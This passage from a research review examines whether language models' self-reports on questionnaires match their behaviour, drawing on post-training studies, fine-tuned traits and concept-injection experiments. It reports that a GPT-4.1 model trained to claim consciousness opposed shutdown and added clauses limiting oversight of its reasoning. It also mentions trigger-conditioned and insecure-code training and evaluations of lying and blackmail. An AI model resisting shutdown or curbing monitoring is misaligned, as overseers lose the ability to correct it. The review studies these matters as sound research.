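| Gap | .08 (−.07 to .24) | .04 (−.07 to .17) |

Warmth rose in 62 of the 67 pairs, by .20 on average, and the average change was positive in every organisation. Distress rose by only .04 on average, and the average change was positive in seven of the 11 organisations.

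The assistants' distress scores are surprisingly high if post-training suppresses claims of distress. The median assistant scored .48, while answering at random would give about .50. The typical gap was also slightly smaller in assistants than in base models. Only a minority of these open models seem to strongly deny distress.

Qwen3.5-35B-A3B is the clearest example. Its distress score fell from .47 as a base model to .08 as an assistant, and its gap grew from −.02 to .37. DeTure also found very high rates of denial in the Qwen 3.5 family. But in the previous generation's model of similar size, the distress score rose from .35 to .42.

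Among assistants, larger models tended to have lower distress scores (a correlation of −.42), while base models' scores had little relation to size (.11). The researchers, who had not planned this comparison, suggest that developers set stricter limits for their most capable models. Alternatively, small assistants may respond less to what the items mean, which would keep their scores closer to .50.

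The researchers also tested the two models in each pair differently. Assistants received a chat template and wrote their own replies, while base models received plain text and could only produce a number from the scale. The researchers dropped the template for base models because, in a pilot test, one gave usable answers only about 5% of the time with it. But Šekrst found that removing the template undid much of an assistant's trained behaviour, so some of the change in warmth may come from the format.

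A greater tendency to agree could explain another part of it. After post-training, agreement rose by .09 to .20 for every forward-keyed facet of the distress scale. It also rose by about .22 for the reverse-keyed items, such as staying calm when things go badly, which points to response bias.

The scale's overall rise of .04 implies an average rise of about .10 on the forward-keyed items. Half the sum of .10 and .22 is .16, which estimates the shift towards agreement, and half their difference is −.06, which estimates the change in distress itself. With 20 forward-keyed and four reverse-keyed items, the shift towards agreement would add .16 × (20 − 4)/24, or about .11, to the score on either scale, which is just over half of the rise in warmth.

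This estimate is rough, because it relies on four reverse-keyed items and assumes that the tendency to agree is equally strong on both scales. But if it is, agreement can't explain the whole result, because warmth rose by .16 more than distress did. Post-training probably made models more likely to describe a pleasant inner life, but by less than .20.

The researchers also tested published checkpoints of the OLMo models and report that the large changes in distress scores occurred during supervised fine-tuning, the stage when Šekrst found that OLMo 2 began to speak as an AI. At least one sequence doesn't fit this pattern well. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 reasoning model's score fell from .55 to .46 after supervised fine-tuning and to .38 after reinforcement learning, and the OLMo 3.1 version scored .25.

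### Learned descriptions without learned sentences

The agreement between the three forms is strong evidence that models' scores don't depend on memorised sentences. But models that had learned a description of AI assistants as cheerful and composed would produce the same agreement, because what the new items measure is about as obvious as what the published ones measure.

*Consciousness Cluster* trained GPT-4.1 to say it was conscious, using 600 examples, none of them about shutdown or monitoring. The model became more negative about being shut down and about people monitoring its reasoning. Three differently worded questionnaires on shutdown would probably give similar results for this model, and the similarity would come from its training on statements about consciousness.

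The warmth scale's items are another reason to suspect that the answers reflect a learned description. The researchers tried to exclude items that presuppose a body, a job or a life history, but some items in the final version are still about enjoying group conversations and imagining oneself as a character in a film. A model can agree with these because they suit a warm personality, even if it does nothing that corresponds to them. Scores for individual items would show whether these items contribute much to the median of .66.

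Campbell and Fiske's test is also more demanding when the measures use different methods, such as a questionnaire and an observer's ratings, because two questionnaires can agree due to something that affects all questionnaires. The three forms differ in wording, but on each one the model rates itself in response to the same kind of prompt. The researchers therefore describe the Inventory as a measure of how models talk about themselves and make no claim about the models' inner states.

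A trained self-description can still affect what a model does. When a simulated user asked the retrained GPT-4.1 to contribute to a proposal for monitoring AI reasoning, it sometimes added clauses limiting the monitoring. A comparable test of the distress scale would give models a hostile user or a task that keeps failing, and check whether models with low scores make fewer rash decisions than high scorers.

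## A questionnaire written for language models and checked against behaviour

The Pinocchio Inventory takes its content from questionnaires written for people. If scores on such questionnaires don't predict what models do, models' descriptions of themselves may have little to do with their conduct, or the questionnaires may measure the wrong traits. Extraversion accounts for a lot of human behaviour, but perhaps for very little of what a chatbot does. One way to find out which explanation is right is to write a questionnaire about things chatbots visibly do, such as refusing harmless requests, and compare the answers with the models' replies to users.

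### Reliable tests that may not be valid

Psychologists call a test reliable if its scores are consistent, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees is reliable but not valid, because its reading stays the same whatever the temperature. Cronbach's alpha and repeated testing provide evidence only of reliability. Evidence of validity has to come from outside the test, and for a test of attitudes the most useful evidence is behaviour.

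In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) examined both qualities in 17 models. They paired each of three questionnaires written for humans with a task that users might give a chatbot.

| Questionnaire | Task | Sign of the trait |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent Sexism Inventory (22 items) | Write 48 reference letters for men and women | Gender-stereotyped wording |
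| Symbolic Racism 2000 Scale (8 items) | Recommend neighbourhoods to Black and white users (200 prompts) | Better-off neighbourhoods for white users |
| Moral Foundations Questionnaire (30 items) | Give advice on 227 dilemmas | Advice that upholds the moral value in question |

Reliability was mixed. When the researchers reworded the items, most models changed their answers about as often as a comparison group of 144 people did. But many models gave different answers when the options appeared in reverse order. Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism questionnaire. Gemma 3 1B kept all its answers on the racism scale when only the prompt's final punctuation changed, but none when the order of the options changed, so it was probably choosing by position.

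Scores on different questionnaires were related much as they are in people. For example, models that scored higher on sexism tended to score higher on racism (a rank correlation of .47), and those that valued fairness more tended to score lower on hostile sexism (−.37). With 17 models, a correlation has to reach about .48 to be statistically significant, so these results are only suggestive.

The questionnaires did not predict behaviour. Among the 16 models that could follow the task instructions (one could not), the correlations between scores and behaviour ranged from weakly positive to strongly negative. The correlations for sexism and racism were negative, so models that gave more acceptable answers tended to behave worse. Jung and colleagues suggest that a blunt statement about women triggers safety training that a request for a reference letter does not.

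Model size could be a simpler explanation for the negative result for racism. Within the Qwen 2.5 family, the gap between the neighbourhoods recommended to white and Black users grew steadily with size, from 0.86 for the smallest model to 3.21 for the largest, on an index that combines seven measures such as income and rent. A small model may have learned too little about San Antonio's neighbourhoods to steer users by race. If larger models have learned about both the neighbourhoods and the approved answers, size alone could produce a negative correlation.

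The measure of sexism has a different problem. Its published list of "communal" words, which count as stereotypically female, includes "her" and "him" but not "his". "Her work" therefore adds to the count while "his work" does not, so letters about women would look more communal even if only the pronouns differed. The study is good evidence that low scores on these questionnaires don't guarantee good conduct, but weaker evidence that the scores are actively misleading. Because the questionnaires were all written for people, the study also can't show whether the problem is self-report or the traits they measure.

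### Three hundred items about what chatbots do

Contreras began with 12 kinds of behaviour that vary between models, according to research on AI systems, including flattery, over-refusal, hedging and unrequested elaboration. For each, the questionnaire had 20 statements to rate from 1 to 5, about half of them reverse-keyed, and five scenarios with four possible responses each. One statement was "I tend to end responses with a caveat or disclaimer." The items described observable habits rather than feelings, and avoided words such as "always", which tend to get the same answer from every model.

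In March 2026, 25 models from 17 developers answered all 300 items 30 times, each time in a fresh conversation. Contreras then applied factor analysis to the 240 statements. This method looks for groups of items, called factors, whose answers rise and fall together, and gives each item a loading showing how closely it follows each factor. Contreras used the first 15 rounds of answers to find the factors and the other 15 to check them.

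A standard procedure suggested 19 factors, many of them small and hard to interpret. Contreras compared solutions with five to nine factors and chose five. He kept statements with absolute loadings of at least .40 on one factor and below .30 on the others, which left 100. The factors were responsiveness (adapting to the user), deference (staying within the request and withholding judgement), guardedness (caution and refusal), boldness (originality and strong opinions) and verbosity (disclaimers, preambles and offers of further help).

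To check whether the same factors appeared in both halves, the study used Tucker's congruence coefficient:

φ = Σᵢ aᵢbᵢ / √(Σᵢ aᵢ² × Σᵢ bᵢ²)

Here aᵢ is the loading of item i in the first half and bᵢ is its loading in the second. The coefficient is 1 if the two sets of loadings are proportional, and researchers usually treat two factors as the same if their coefficient is .95 or more. All five factors had coefficients of at least .957 and alphas of at least .930.

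Both halves came from the same 25 models, however, so the congruence mostly shows that the models repeat their answers. It doesn't show that other models would produce the same factors. When Contreras repeated the analysis without OpenAI's four models, the congruence for verbosity fell to .611. The five-factor model also fitted the second half poorly, scoring .528 on an index for which Contreras had set a minimum of .90 in advance.

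### Comparing the answers with 2,500 replies

For the behavioural check, the models replied five times to each of 20 casual requests, four per factor. One user wanted to know the difference between a crocodile and an alligator. Another was writing a thriller and needed a realistic scene about getting a fake driving licence.

A panel of three language models judged all 2,500 replies, and the 151 human raters judged 300 of them. No language model judged replies from its own developer's models. Both groups used the same five statements. The one for guardedness was "The AI held back from fully engaging with what was asked." Half the time, at random, a rater or judge saw a version with the opposite meaning, which limits the effect of any tendency to agree.

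The table compares the 25 models' average scores. The last column adjusts the first for unreliable measurement.

| | Self-report and humans | Self-report and judges | Humans and judges | Reliability of human ratings | Self-report and humans, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | .18 | .53 | .59 | .47 | .26 |
| Deference | −.10 | .14 | .25 | .31 | −.18 |
| Guardedness | −.14 | −.11 | .63 | .62 | −.18 |
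| Boldness | .10 | −.11 | .55 | .50 | .14 |
| Verbosity | .40 | .20 | .53 | .31 | .71 |
| Average | .09 | .13 | .51 | | |

People and model judges largely agreed about which models were cautious or wordy, but the models' own answers had little relation to either group's ratings. The 95% confidence interval for the average correlation with human ratings was −.07 to .18.

For Responsiveness, self-reports correlated at .53 with ratings by language-model judges but only .18 with ratings by people. The difference is barely significant (p = .04) and would not remain significant after correcting for testing five factors. If the difference is real, a researcher who checked this scale only against model judges would have thought it worked.

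### Correcting for unreliable ratings

A low correlation could arise because the ratings are noisy. If raters could hardly tell models apart, even accurate self-reports would fail to match their ratings. Researchers estimate this effect by splitting each model's ratings into two random halves and correlating the two sets of averages. They then adjust the result upwards, because each half contains only half the data. With that reliability, they can correct the observed correlation:

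corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of self-report × reliability of ratings)

For guardedness, the two reliabilities are .975 and .62, and the square root of their product is .78. A perfect correlation between self-reported and actual guardedness would thus appear as about .78, and a true correlation of .50 would appear as about .39. The observed correlation was −.14, or −.18 after correction. Guardedness had the most reliable human ratings of the five factors and the closest agreement between people and judges, so noisy ratings are a poor explanation for the low correlation. Claude Opus 4.6's self-reported guardedness was two standard deviations below average, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

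However, self-reported guardedness correlated at .35 with human ratings on the four requests designed to bring out caution. The other 16 requests, such as asking when the Roman Empire fell, may be a poor test of caution because they give a model less reason to hold back. But the typical model had only seven ratings on those four cautionary requests, and the correlation was not statistically significant.

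For verbosity, the correction raises .40 to about .7, which would be a strong relation. The uncorrected estimate is very uncertain, though (confidence interval −.18 to .70), and depends heavily on GPT-5.4 Nano, which had both the lowest self-rating, 3.7 standard deviations below average, and the lowest human rating. The scores Contreras lists for individual models give a correlation of about .35, slightly below the reported .40, and only about .11 without GPT-5.4 Nano. Self-reported verbosity also had little relation to the number of words the models wrote (.12), whereas human ratings of verbosity were more closely related to it (.44).

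### Consistent answers to new questions

The models could not have memorised these items from a published questionnaire, and the traits did not come from human psychology. The answers were still highly consistent and mostly failed to predict behaviour. Writing new items therefore removes one source of parroted answers but does not make the answers informative, because models can also draw on a learned description of AI assistants to answer new items.

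Response bias could also produce this consistency, since Meyer and colleagues found that it raises alphas on scales without reverse-keyed items. About half the original statements were reverse-keyed, but the factor analysis regrouped them, and the published scoring key counts every item on a given scale in the same direction. Agreeing with any responsiveness or deference item lowers that scale's score, while agreeing with any item on the other three scales raises it. Contreras acknowledges that a tendency to agree may inflate the alphas, but describes only boldness and verbosity as lacking reverse-keyed items.

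Two items on the responsiveness scale are close to opposites, yet disagreeing with either one raises a model's responsiveness score. One is "I treat user instructions as a starting point rather than a fixed specification", and the other is about following instructions exactly, even when a different approach would work better. On the deference scale, a model gets a low score by agreeing with 26 mostly sensible statements, such as one about matching the length of a reply to the question. Every model scored below 2 out of 5, so the scale may largely measure how often a model chooses "strongly agree" over "agree".

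The three strongest correlations between the new scales also suggest response bias. Responsiveness and deference, which both give higher scores for disagreeing with items, correlated at .43. Boldness and guardedness give higher scores for agreeing, and they correlated negatively with responsiveness (−.63) and deference (−.64) respectively. Bias can't be the only cause, since a single tendency to agree would have produced one factor rather than five.

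Uninformative self-report and unsuitable traits are two possible explanations for the gap between answers and behaviour. A third is that the new scales may partly measure how readily models agree with statements. Scales with equal numbers of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items would test more fairly whether models can describe their own habits.

An earlier version of the study averaged items that ran in opposite directions. Correcting this scoring mistake removed a positive correlation for guardedness but did not change the main conclusion.

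### Statements and scenarios that disagree

In the 60 scenario items, models were asked to choose the response they would be most likely to give. If both formats measured the same habits, a model that described itself as apologetic in the statements should also have chosen more apologetic responses in the scenarios. But the average correlation between the two formats was −.067, so a model's score on one did not help predict its score on the other.

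Both formats are self-reports, so the disagreement can't come from a gap between what models say they do and what they actually do. Models seem to answer the two kinds of question differently, much as their scenario and questionnaire profiles differed in earlier studies. The problem may be smaller than the figure implies, because each of the 12 behaviours had only five scenarios. The statements were also roughly balanced within each behaviour. That would cancel much of the response bias, and could leave little else to distinguish the models.

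### How much 25 models and 20 requests can show

With 25 models, a single correlation must be about .40 to be statistically significant, and Contreras estimates that confirming a true correlation of .40 would take about 50 models. Models from the same developer are also likely to resemble each other, which makes the effective sample size smaller than 25. The study can rule out a strong average relation between self-report and behaviour, but there could still be a moderate one for a particular factor.

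People agreed only modestly about individual replies, with coefficients from .18 for responsiveness to .43 for guardedness. Averaging over many ratings helps, but people rated only 7 to 19 different replies per model, and the requests behind those replies varied between models. A model could therefore look more guarded because more of its rated replies were about fake licences than about crocodiles. The reliability estimates may not reflect this, because the ratings were split at random, so two ratings of the same reply could fall into different halves. If so, the human averages are less reliable than they appear, and the corrections are too small.

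Broad traits are also only weakly related to behaviour in people. According to *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, human personality traits rarely correlate above about .20 with specific behaviours, while people's stated intentions about a particular behaviour correlate with it at about .47. An average of .09 is low, but closer to the human figure for traits than it first seems.

### Asking about one behaviour at a time

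*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* tested whether more specific questions would help. Eleven models answered questions about their attitudes and intentions in a particular task, such as how carefully they intended to turn over cards in a gambling game, and then did the task. The paper correlated each model's answers with its own behaviour across about 54 combinations of settings and instructions, which measures whether the two change together. These correlations don't show whether a model that rates itself as more cautious than others behaves more cautiously than they do.

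When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the average correlation was .40 across tasks on risk-taking, honesty and sycophancy. The best Big Five traits reached only .06 to .07. But a model that can see its earlier answers may simply act in line with them, so the researchers also put the questions and the task in separate conversations.

Most of the relation remained for honesty, measured by how models expressed and revised their confidence (.67 fell to .53). It disappeared for sycophancy (.47 fell to −.07). The models' answers about sycophancy were fairly similar in both arrangements (a correlation of .59), but their behaviour was not (−.02). Answering the questions had apparently changed how they behaved afterwards.

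A fourth task measured stereotyped associations. The more strongly a model said it intended to avoid bias, the more stereotyped its responses were, which was the opposite of what the researchers expected. This held both in the same conversation (−.59) and in separate ones (−.66). When the questions were in a separate conversation, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive relation across all four tasks, in the direction the researchers expected for each task.

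## Asking models about traits they were given by researchers

When a model rates its own caution or warmth, nobody knows the right answer in advance, and even a right answer may come from text about AI assistants. Researchers can avoid both problems by first giving the model a tendency or internal state that no public text attributes to it, then asking it to describe itself. The questions can be ordinary because the trait is new. If the model reports the trait correctly, it can't have recalled the answer from the web, though it may have learned it from the training that produced the trait.

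### Models trained to take risks

In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of a behaviour without naming it. In one setting, the examples were choices between a risky and a safe option, such as a 50% chance of a large reward or a smaller reward for certain. Some models learned to take the risk and others to play safe. The researchers then asked the models about their attitude to risk, with no examples in the prompt. According to *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025), the models described their new tendencies with significant accuracy. Training in both directions is a useful control because a model that called itself a risk-taker regardless of its training would be wrong in one of the two groups.

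In a second setting, models learned to write insecure code, and in a third, they learned a game in which they try to get a person to say a secret word without using it themselves. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, reran all three with open models. They asked the models questions such as "Do you write secure or insecure code?" and had them rate their attitude to risk from 0 to 100, which is very close to a questionnaire item.

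| Answers that described the trained behaviour | Training changed all layers | Training changed one layer |
|---|---|---|
| Risky choices | 100% | 100% |
| Insecure code | 82% | 85% |
| Secret word "ring" | 72% | 66% |
| Secret word "spring" | 68% | 56% |

Bozoukov and colleagues don't report rates for the models before training, so it's hard to say how far each figure rose. To check whether any internal change would have the same effect, they applied the change produced by training on code to a model asked about risk. Only 10% to 11% of the answers described risk-taking. When they applied the risk change to a model asked about code, the corresponding rate was 18% to 22%. The two changes also had almost nothing in common, which suggests that the models had not gained a general ability to examine themselves.

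### A fact about the model or a push towards a word

The fine-tuning examples don't mention a liking for risk, so the models were not quoting them. But the models could still have learned something simpler than a fact about themselves. Each layer of a language model produces activations, long lists of numbers that represent the text so far. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, examined how training on risky or safe choices changed the activations of Gemma 3 12B. The change was in almost the same direction whatever the model was reading, even a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. For a model trained to play safe, the words closest to this direction included "cautious" and "lowering". Adding a fixed direction to the activations, with no other change to the model, produced the self-reports just as well.

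Wang and colleagues suggest that the model already has a general-purpose representation of risk and that training pushes its activations towards it. That shift would explain both why the model picks the risky lottery and why it answers "risk" when asked whether it prefers risk or safety. The answer depends on the tendency, so it comes close to meeting Šekrst's causation condition, and a reader would learn something true from it. But a model in this state might say "risk" about anybody, which researchers could easily check by asking it how a typical person would choose. If its rating of other people rose as much as its rating of itself, the training would have made risk a more likely answer in general.

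Many real traits are conditional, and conditional tendencies seem harder for models to report. Wang and colleagues also trained models to take risks only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. The models learned this almost perfectly but were poor at reporting that they had a trigger, although Betley and colleagues got better results on the same task.

### Preferences chosen at random

A single push towards "risk" can't explain reports about many unrelated preferences at once. Plunkett and colleagues tested such reports by inventing preferences for 100 characters, each of whom shopped for one kind of thing. Macbeth, for example, was looking for a condo. Each option had five attributes, and the character chose the option with the higher value:

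value = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ

Here xᵢ is attribute i on a standardised scale, and wᵢ is a weight drawn at random between −100 and 100. Suppose Macbeth's weights are −60 for floor area and 80 for ceiling height, and the other attributes are equal. A large condo with low ceilings (floor area 0.9, ceiling height 0.2) has a value of −38. A small one with high ceilings (floor area 0.3, ceiling height 0.6) has a value of 30, so Macbeth chooses the small one.

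The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices per character, without showing the models the weights. They used new choices to estimate the weights each model had learned, which correlated with the intended weights at .84 and .87. In separate conversations, they asked the models how heavily they weighed each attribute when choosing for each character. The table shows how well these reports matched the weights estimated from the choices.

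| Correlation between reports and choices | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Reports from the model before fine-tuning | .10 | −.01 |
| After training on choices | .54 | .50 |
| After further training on correct reports for other characters | .74 | .75 |
| New characters, before training on reports | .46 | .40 |
| New characters, after training on reports | .71 | .70 |

The first row, which compares the original models' reports with the fine-tuned models' choices, shows that common sense about condos was of little help, as one would expect when a character is as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. The fine-tuned models must therefore have learned the preferences from the choices they were trained on. The last two rows are more like an ordinary questionnaire because the models had not been given a preference, but common sense could guide both their choices and their reports.

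The models were also answering as Macbeth and the other characters, so they may have stored Macbeth's taste in condos much as they would a fact about anyone else, without learning anything about themselves. Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether the models introspected, and note that training on the choices could, as a side effect, have disposed the models to give the right reports.

### Choices learned before reports

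*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) found that accurate reports can come much later than the choices, so the side effect isn't automatic. The researchers trained Qwen3-32B on the same kind of choices and tested it at two points. At the first, its choices correlated at .82 with the intended preferences, but its reports correlated at only .25 with its choices. By the second, these correlations had risen to .92 and .83, still without any training on reports. Models with 4 and 8 billion parameters learned the choices well, but their reports ended up somewhat negatively correlated with their choices, which the researchers can't explain. A questionnaire given to the 32B model at the first point would have missed real and fairly stable preferences.

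Atkinson and colleagues then looked for a common cause of choices and reports. They added a new character to both the early and the late version of the model, repeating this to get 32 matched pairs. For each model, they estimated how much each part of the newly trained weights contributed to the choices and the reports. The two patterns of contributions had an average similarity of .34 in the models with accurate reports and .08 in the others, where 1 would mean identical. In the accurate group, the weights that mattered most for both tasks were around layer 38 of 64. In the inaccurate group, the weights behind the choices were mostly around layer 49, perhaps too late for the parts of the model that produce reports to use them.

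The researchers found support for this when they switched on only the weights that mattered most for one task and tested the model on the other. Models with accurate reports needed 8 to 12 times fewer of these weights to recover the same share of the effect, which is good evidence that their choices and reports share a cause. The two groups overlapped, though, so researchers can't yet use this method to determine whether any one model's report is grounded.

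### Whether another model could give the same report

In an earlier experiment, Binder, Chua and colleagues (*Looking Inward*, 2024) compared how well a model predicts itself with how well another model predicts it. They trained Llama 3.1 70B to predict features of its own answers, such as the second character of its reply to a given prompt. They then trained GPT-4o to predict the retrained Llama rather than the original, which matters because *Strangers to Themselves* and others have found that such training also changes a model's behaviour. On new kinds of prompt, Llama predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. With the roles reversed, GPT-4o scored 49.4% and Llama 36.6%, so the result doesn't come from one model being better at prediction.

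The researchers also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When they then asked the model about itself, its answers matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time, although the new training had included no questions about itself.

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* objects that two models with different training may differ in ways that give each an advantage in predicting its own outputs, without any introspection. Binder and colleagues suggest a modest mechanism, in which the model works out its answer internally and then reads off the second character of that answer. This would explain why the models couldn't predict features of longer replies, such as the main character of a story they would write, and it wouldn't require any knowledge of a trait. Whether a model would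 give way to a user who asked "Are you sure?" is much closer to an attitude, and on that question Llama predicted its own behavior correctly 74.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 76.5% of the time.

### Putting a concept into a model's activations

Researchers can also create an internal state that lasts for a single conversation, without training the model. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) suggests that this may involve mechanisms related to those in the fine-tuning experiments, because adding a single direction is sometimes enough to produce the self-reports in those experiments too.

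Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, recorded a Claude model's activations for a request such as "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. The difference, v, represents bread. Lindsey then added it to the activations, h, at one layer while the model read and answered a different question:

h′ = h + αv

The strength of the injection is α. The prompt explained that a researcher could inject "thoughts" and asked whether the model detected one and what it was about. To succeed, the model had to say yes before mentioning the concept, name it correctly and write coherently.

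With the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. None of the released models reported a thought in 100 trials without an injection, so their false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%. Base models did worse, with many false alarms and no more correct detections than false ones.

The order of the answer matters because injecting a concept also makes a model more likely to talk about it. Lindsey points out that a model pushed towards the word "love" may say "I am thinking about love" simply because it has to end the sentence with something. A fine-tuned model could answer "risk" for the same reason. It is harder to explain this way why a model would say yes before naming the concept, and injections did not make Opus 4.1 say yes to unrelated questions. Opus 4.1 also did about as well (18%) when the prompt invited it to discuss any concept it liked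 if it detected nothing, so it wasn't saying yes just to be able to mention the word.

Lindsey also excludes cases where a model infers its state by reading its own output. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, are less strict. When Gemini judges from its own steady, predictable replies that its temperature is low, they count this as minimal introspection because the temperature setting caused the report.

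Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable and context-dependent" and warns that the setting is unlike any in normal use. A model may invent its description of how an injected thought feels even when it has named the thought correctly.

### Noticing that something is wrong

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment on two large open models with 821 concepts. At the best layer, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 53.9% of its usable replies and Llama 3.1 405B in 31.7%. Neither model reported one in its control trials, of which Qwen had 30 and Llama 50. The models were much worse at naming the injected concept, with best rates of 13.9% and 12.9%. When Qwen named the wrong concept, it guessed "apple" 74.8% of the time.

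The models' wrong guesses were unrelated to the injected concept, which suggests that they couldn't even partly sense it. Stopping the injection before the model began its reply barely affected detection, but at later layers it made the model much less likely to mention the concept. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect a disturbance and then guess at its content, often reaching the right answer only because the injection keeps pushing them towards it.

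Some of the detections were probably false. At many layers, Qwen was just as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself. Even with one of the better settings, 29% of its usable replies reported feeling as though it had hands. Reports of an injected thought were more common than this, so Lederman and Mahowald think a real effect remains.

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) doubt that the models detect injections specifically. They added trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept, but its activations were left unchanged. When the models could answer only that a thought had been injected or that nothing had happened, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often called these trials injections too. That answer is defensible, since the researchers had put the idea there through the prompt. A fairer test added a third option, manipulation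 through the text. On that test, Llama performed near chance, and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

Qwen's preference for one answer looks like response bias, so its failure is weak evidence about what it can detect. Singh and colleagues also couldn't test the Claude models that Lindsey used. They conclude only that the original test can't distinguish awareness of an injection from a general sensitivity to anything unusual. They add that simply flagging an injection whenever activations become unusually large would often give the right answer without representing the model's own state.

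Lindsey's definition partly allows for this, since it accepts that a model may notice only that a thought was unusual. Lederman and Mahowald likewise see anomaly detection as a limited form of introspection, comparable to people noticing something and then making up an explanation. The disagreement is partly about what "introspection" should cover. Who is right hardly matters for questionnaires, because a model's rating of its anxiety is no use if the model can tell only that something is odd.

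*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, November 2026) used a task where a bias toward answering yes wouldn't help. The researchers gave OLMo 3 32B nine sentences, altered its activations on one of them and asked it which one. Guessing would be right 11.1% of the time. They also trained a simple classifier to identify that sentence from the model's activations at the point where it had to answer.

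| Stage of training | Classifier | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

The classifier was right 37.2% of the time even before training, when the model's weights were random. An injection evidently leaves a trace that is very easy to find, so a model that locates it need not have any wider access to its own workings. The early gap also shows that a model can carry information about its state without being able to report it, though part of the gap could come from the test, because the classifier learned from 288 labelled examples and the model saw none. When the injection was made at a slightly later layer, the released model's accuracy fell from 89.6% to 37.7%.

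### From instilled traits to ordinary ratings

The fine-tuning experiments are more encouraging for questionnaires. Assistants presumably describe their own code as secure by default, yet Bozoukov and colleagues' model usually called its code insecure after training that never used the word. A model's answers can therefore reflect a real change in its behaviour rather than a learned description of AI assistants. But the researchers had instilled one strong, narrow tendency and asked about that tendency. Questions about whether a model is forgiving or conscientious are much vaguer, and the training data contain many ready-made answers to them.

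The prompts also helped by telling the models what to look for inside themselves, which questionnaires don't do. One of Bozoukov and colleagues' questions told the model that it had been fine-tuned to choose between lotteries in a particular way. Lindsey's prompt explained injections in advance, and the result almost vanished without that explanation. When the question was only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", 2 of 50 injections led to a reply that suggested awareness of the concept.

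*Don't Ask* comes closest to joining the two kinds of research. Martorell and Bianchi pushed the activations of eight open models along directions for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity, then asked the models to rate these states from 0 to 9. The ratings moved the expected way in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state, so an internal state can influence a rating. The influence was slight in ordinary conversations. Even where ratings clearly rose with the state measured before the question, that state explained only 2.0% of their variation on average. The state measured just after the question explained 13.6% in the corresponding cases, but asking had changed the state a great deal, and a question about the length of the previous reply changed it just as much.

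Combining the designs would give a more direct answer. Researchers could train a model on dialogues in which the assistant holds grudges but its character is never described. They could then confirm that the model holds grudges against new users and give it the BFI-44. If it still rated itself 5 for "Has a forgiving nature", the rating would almost certainly come from a learned description.

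## Testing whether a self-report is about the model or about AI in general

If researchers did not train a trait into a model themselves, they can still check the model's answers about that trait against its behaviour, but a match doesn't show that the answers are about this model in particular. A model that calls itself helpful will usually be right just because most AI assistants are helpful. Researchers also have to show that the answers fit the model better than a description of AI assistants in general would.

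Blandfort and Pawar made this comparison in *Strangers to Themselves*. They asked 12 models to predict their own behaviour in nine evaluations, which tested for behaviours such as lying under pressure, misusing tools, breaking an airline's rules for a persistent customer and blackmail. Six of the 12 were small or medium-sized. The other six were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each counted once with step-by-step reasoning and once without.

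### Predicting where a model will give in

In the sycophancy evaluation, a model answers multiple-choice questions from the knowledge test MMLU, and the user then insists that a different option is correct. Each of the 57 subjects in the test, such as law or chemistry, is a condition. For each condition, the measured rate is the share of initially correct answers, out of 20 questions, that the model abandons. The researchers also describe the situation to the model and ask it to predict in how many of 100 such cases it would change its answer.

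They score the predictions by their correlation with the measured rates:

r = Σᵢ(ŷᵢ − ŷ_avg)(yᵢ − y_avg) / √(Σᵢ(ŷᵢ − ŷ_avg)² × Σᵢ(yᵢ − y_avg)²)

Here yᵢ is the measured rate in condition i, ŷᵢ is the predicted rate, and y_avg and ŷ_avg are their averages. Suppose a model gives in 10%, 30% and 50% of the time in three subjects, and predicts 0%, 10% and 5%. The correlation is .50, because the model correctly predicts that its rate is lowest in the first subject but wrongly predicts that it is highest in the second. Its predictions are also 25 points too low on average. The correlation does not measure this error, so the researchers report it separately.

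Llama 3.3 70B predicted 0% for every subject. A constant prediction can't show where a model is more likely to give in, so it counts as a correlation of zero. When Llama was given the exact questions, its predictions reached a correlation of .20. The average rate at which the other models gave in reached .37, and calculating it doesn't require asking Llama anything.

Even a perfect predictor would not reach a correlation of 1, because the measured rates are noisy. If a model's true rate in a subject is 30%, a measurement based on 20 questions will typically be off by about 10 percentage points. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated a noise ceiling, the highest correlation that could be expected from a perfect predictor. They simulated pairs of repeated measurements, calculated how well the two agreed (the reliability), and took the square root. A reliability of .64, for example, gives a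 ceiling of .80. They excluded combinations of model and evaluation with a reliability below .50 or with constant behaviour, which left 93 of 108.

### Taking the model out of the question

The main control is to ask the same question about "capable AI agents in general" instead of "you". If the answers are equally accurate, asking about the model itself added nothing. A related control uses the other models' answers about themselves. Those answers can't draw on knowledge of the target model, so whatever they correctly predict about it must be common to the models.

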